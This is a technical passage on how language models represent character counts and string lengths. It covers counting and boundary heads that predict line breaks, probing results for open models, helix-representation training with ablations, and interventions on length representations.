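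Gurnee and colleagues explain the solution with a simplified head. It gives a fixed weight $\alpha$ to each of the $j$ subtokens since the last line break, and the remaining weight, $1 - \alpha j$, to the line break itself. Suppose that the line break contributes a zero vector and that a subtoken with $\ell_i$ characters contributes $\ell_i u$, where $u$ is a fixed vector. The head's output is then

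$$(1 - \alpha j)\cdot 0 + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{j}\ell_i u = \alpha C u,$$

where $C$ is the number of characters on the line. The line break is an attention sink, like the start token in other models. Here the output grows in proportion to the count instead of flattening out, but only until the weights run out. With $\alpha = 0.05$, that happens after 20 subtokens.

The real heads are cruder. One attends to the line break for about the first four subtokens, and during that span its output favours counts of 5 to 20. After that, its output favours a count of about 40, roughly eight subtokens of five characters each, adjusted up if the recent subtokens are long and down if they are short. Other heads stop attending to the line break at different distances from it. Each first-layer head contributes something close to a straight line, and the sum of their outputs is curved. Five heads in the first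 layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

At each line break, the model also represents the width of the line that just ended, which it seems to compute in a similar way. Later heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this width with the current count. Before a boundary head transforms them, the directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine of only about 0.25. After the head's query and key transformations, the cosine is close to 1 for a width slightly greater than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

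The output of a single boundary head is not enough to tell how many characters remain. One head has similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the outputs of two others in the same layer vary most over different ranges, and the sum of all three distinguishes 5 from 17.

In the last step, the model combines the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the next word. Near the end of the network, these two quantities vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted whether a line break came next with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. Some errors occur because the model predicts the wrong next word.

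### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether the model uses the count it represents, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace at one early layer. Haiku's prediction error rose sharply when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. As a control, they removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with other values. They subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different one, at the last two subtokens in three adjacent early layers. Altering only the six dimensions of the count subspace changed whether Haiku predicted a line break. This is stronger evidence than the removal, because general damage to the model would not make its predictions follow the substituted count. They controlled line breaking in the same way through the number of characters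 remaining.

Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers find inputs that disrupt it. Some of the counting heads attend to the string `@@` as well as to line breaks. Git, a program that tracks changes to code, uses `@@` as a delimiter, and the count of characters in a line may need to restart there. Inserting `@@` into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length disrupted the line-break prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original.

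Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break but left it as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly delimiters or fragments of code, and many of these also drew attention away from the line breaks.

The researchers began with probes and interventions but made little progress, in hindsight because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They did not know to separate the line width from the current count, and they did not expect the width to appear only at line breaks. They learned what to look for from the dictionary features.

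A poor probe score can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong quantity or readout point. The code length task, whose labels are measured in lexer tokens, also has this risk.

### The same count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the probing on models with public weights, using web text wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Best $R^2$ for the character count | Line breaks predicted correctly |
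|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) |
| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.724 | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.868 | 77.9% |

GPT-2 does badly on both measures. Even the largest GPT-2 predicts far fewer breaks correctly than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size is not the reason. T-Tech suspects a difference in training data. GPT-2's learned position vectors supply token position automatically, but its low $R^2$ suggests that the architecture does not supply the character count in the same way. A comparison with untrained models would test this directly.

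The probe reads the character count slightly better from the smaller of the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicts many more line breaks correctly. A readable count is therefore not enough for predicting line breaks well. The smaller model is probably worse at a later step, such as inferring the line width or comparing it with the count.

### Training the count instead of the output

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better representation of the character count would improve line breaking. They used Llama-3.1-8B and web documents wrapped at widths of up to 300 characters. They measured error as the number of characters by which a predicted break misses the target width, allowing for the length of the next word.

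They added a small set of trainable weights to the first six layers and kept the original weights frozen. In ordinary fine-tuning, these new weights learn to improve the model's next-token predictions. In the alternative, training ignores the predictions and only moves the layer 5 vectors towards an ideal helix, which places the count $v$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \frac{v}{T}\right), \qquad T = 155.$$

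Todd and colleagues read these coordinates from the vectors with three linear probes they had trained on the original model. They also tried simpler targets and other sets of directions.

| What training adjusts | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 13.5 |
| Next-token predictions | 4.6 |
| Helix, read by three probes | 7.3 |
| Plain count, read by one probe | 7.9 |
| Cosine and sine only | 8.2 |
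| Helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Helix in the top three PCA directions | 13.2 |

Training the count helps, even though the training never rewards a correct line break. The helix lowers the error by only 0.6 characters more than the plain count does, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the curved target. A helix in random directions lowers the error by 2.9 characters, compared with 6.2 for the best version, so nearly half of the gain doesn't depend on choosing the right directions. Perhaps the training makes the network compute the count more accurately, whichever directions hold the result.

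Ordinary fine-tuning helped most when the model had seen only one to three earlier lines, cutting the error from 32.9 to 6.8 characters. Much of the base model's error may therefore come from inferring the line width rather than from counting. With five or more earlier lines, the model trained on the helix and the one trained on predictions had errors within about 0.4 characters of each other.

#### What the ablations show

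Todd and colleagues also removed the top three PCA directions of the average count vectors from the base model at layer 5, which raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect. Llama therefore uses information in the PCA directions.

They then removed the three directions that their probes used. This had little effect at widths up to 150, the range on which they had trained the probes, but the error rose at greater widths. A probe had predicted the count from the same layer with an $R^2$ of 0.86, so a count can be easy to predict from directions that the model does not need.

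A regression finds the combination of values that best predicts the count, but later layers may use a different combination. However, the result doesn't rule out that the model uses the probes' directions, because several directions encode the count and the model may use the others when some are missing.

A cleaner helix did not always go with better line breaking either. The ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the base model's helix coordinates, 73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 93% after training on the helix. The model with ordinary fine-tuning had the lowest error.

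Copying the helix coordinates from either trained model into the base model lowered the error only from 13.5 to 12.9. Todd and colleagues had to copy 1,024 directions to recover about two-thirds of the gain from helix training at layer 5. Training on the helix therefore changed much more than the three coordinates it targeted. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%.

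The helix may partly reflect the range of counts in these tests. T-Tech found that the curves in Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2 make one turn in about 155 characters, close to the wrapping width of 150. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300, the curve in Llama did not make a second turn, and the ideal helix explained only 18% of the variance. The experiments are stronger evidence for a curved representation of the count than for a repeating helix.

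### Line position and the length of a whole input

Predicting the next token in fixed-width text requires a character count, because a line break is unlikely before a certain point on the line and very likely once the text reaches it. The length of a whole code snippet is rarely as useful. A Java method ends when its code is complete and its brackets are closed, regardless of its length, and filling in masked tokens rarely depends on length either.

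The length of a finished string becomes useful when it predicts the length of another. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with prompts containing several random strings of equal length. They gave the model two strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and then a third. At the closing marks of the first two, they replaced all the model's activations with those from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when the prompt itself contained shorter strings.

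This is the best evidence that a model uses the length of a complete string. The strings were random, so the model couldn't tell from their content where the next one should end. Three attention heads in layer 18 compare the stored length with the current position, using curves aligned much like those in Haiku. Dunefsky and colleagues first found these heads in another task, in which the prompt asks for a sentence with a given number of words.

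They then searched a large collection of text for places where the heads' output resembled their output at the end of such a sentence. They found examples near the ends of DNA sequences, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. They picked the examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so the search shows where the model may be counting down but not how often it does.

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, predicted how many tokens of a summary a model had already written. Predictions from the second layer's attention output were especially accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 or more in Llama-2-7B. Multiplying the most informative values by negative numbers made summaries longer, and multiplying them by positive numbers made summaries shorter. These effects were most consistent when the prompt specified the lengths. Changing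 the least informative values had little effect.

*How Much is Left?* reports a similar result for the number of tokens still to come. Adding its probe's direction to the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B lengthened answers to school mathematics problems, and subtracting it shortened them. The paper also gives one reason why a model might represent the length of its input, which is that prompt length weakly predicts answer length. On the same problems, a regression on prompt length had an average error of 52.4 tokens, compared with 58.7 for a constant guess and 42.3 for the probe. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses this relationship.

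None of these studies changes a model's representation of the length of a whole code snippet to see whether its output changes. A probe might score well on code length by reading the count of characters since the last line break, which the model uses to break lines. *INSPECT* removed the line breaks from its Java methods, so at the last token of a causal model this count would equal the length of the whole method. This would help mainly with short methods. Llama's curve is regular over 150 characters, or about 50 lexer tokens at three characters per token, as in `add_numbers`, and that covers only the first of the five length bins.
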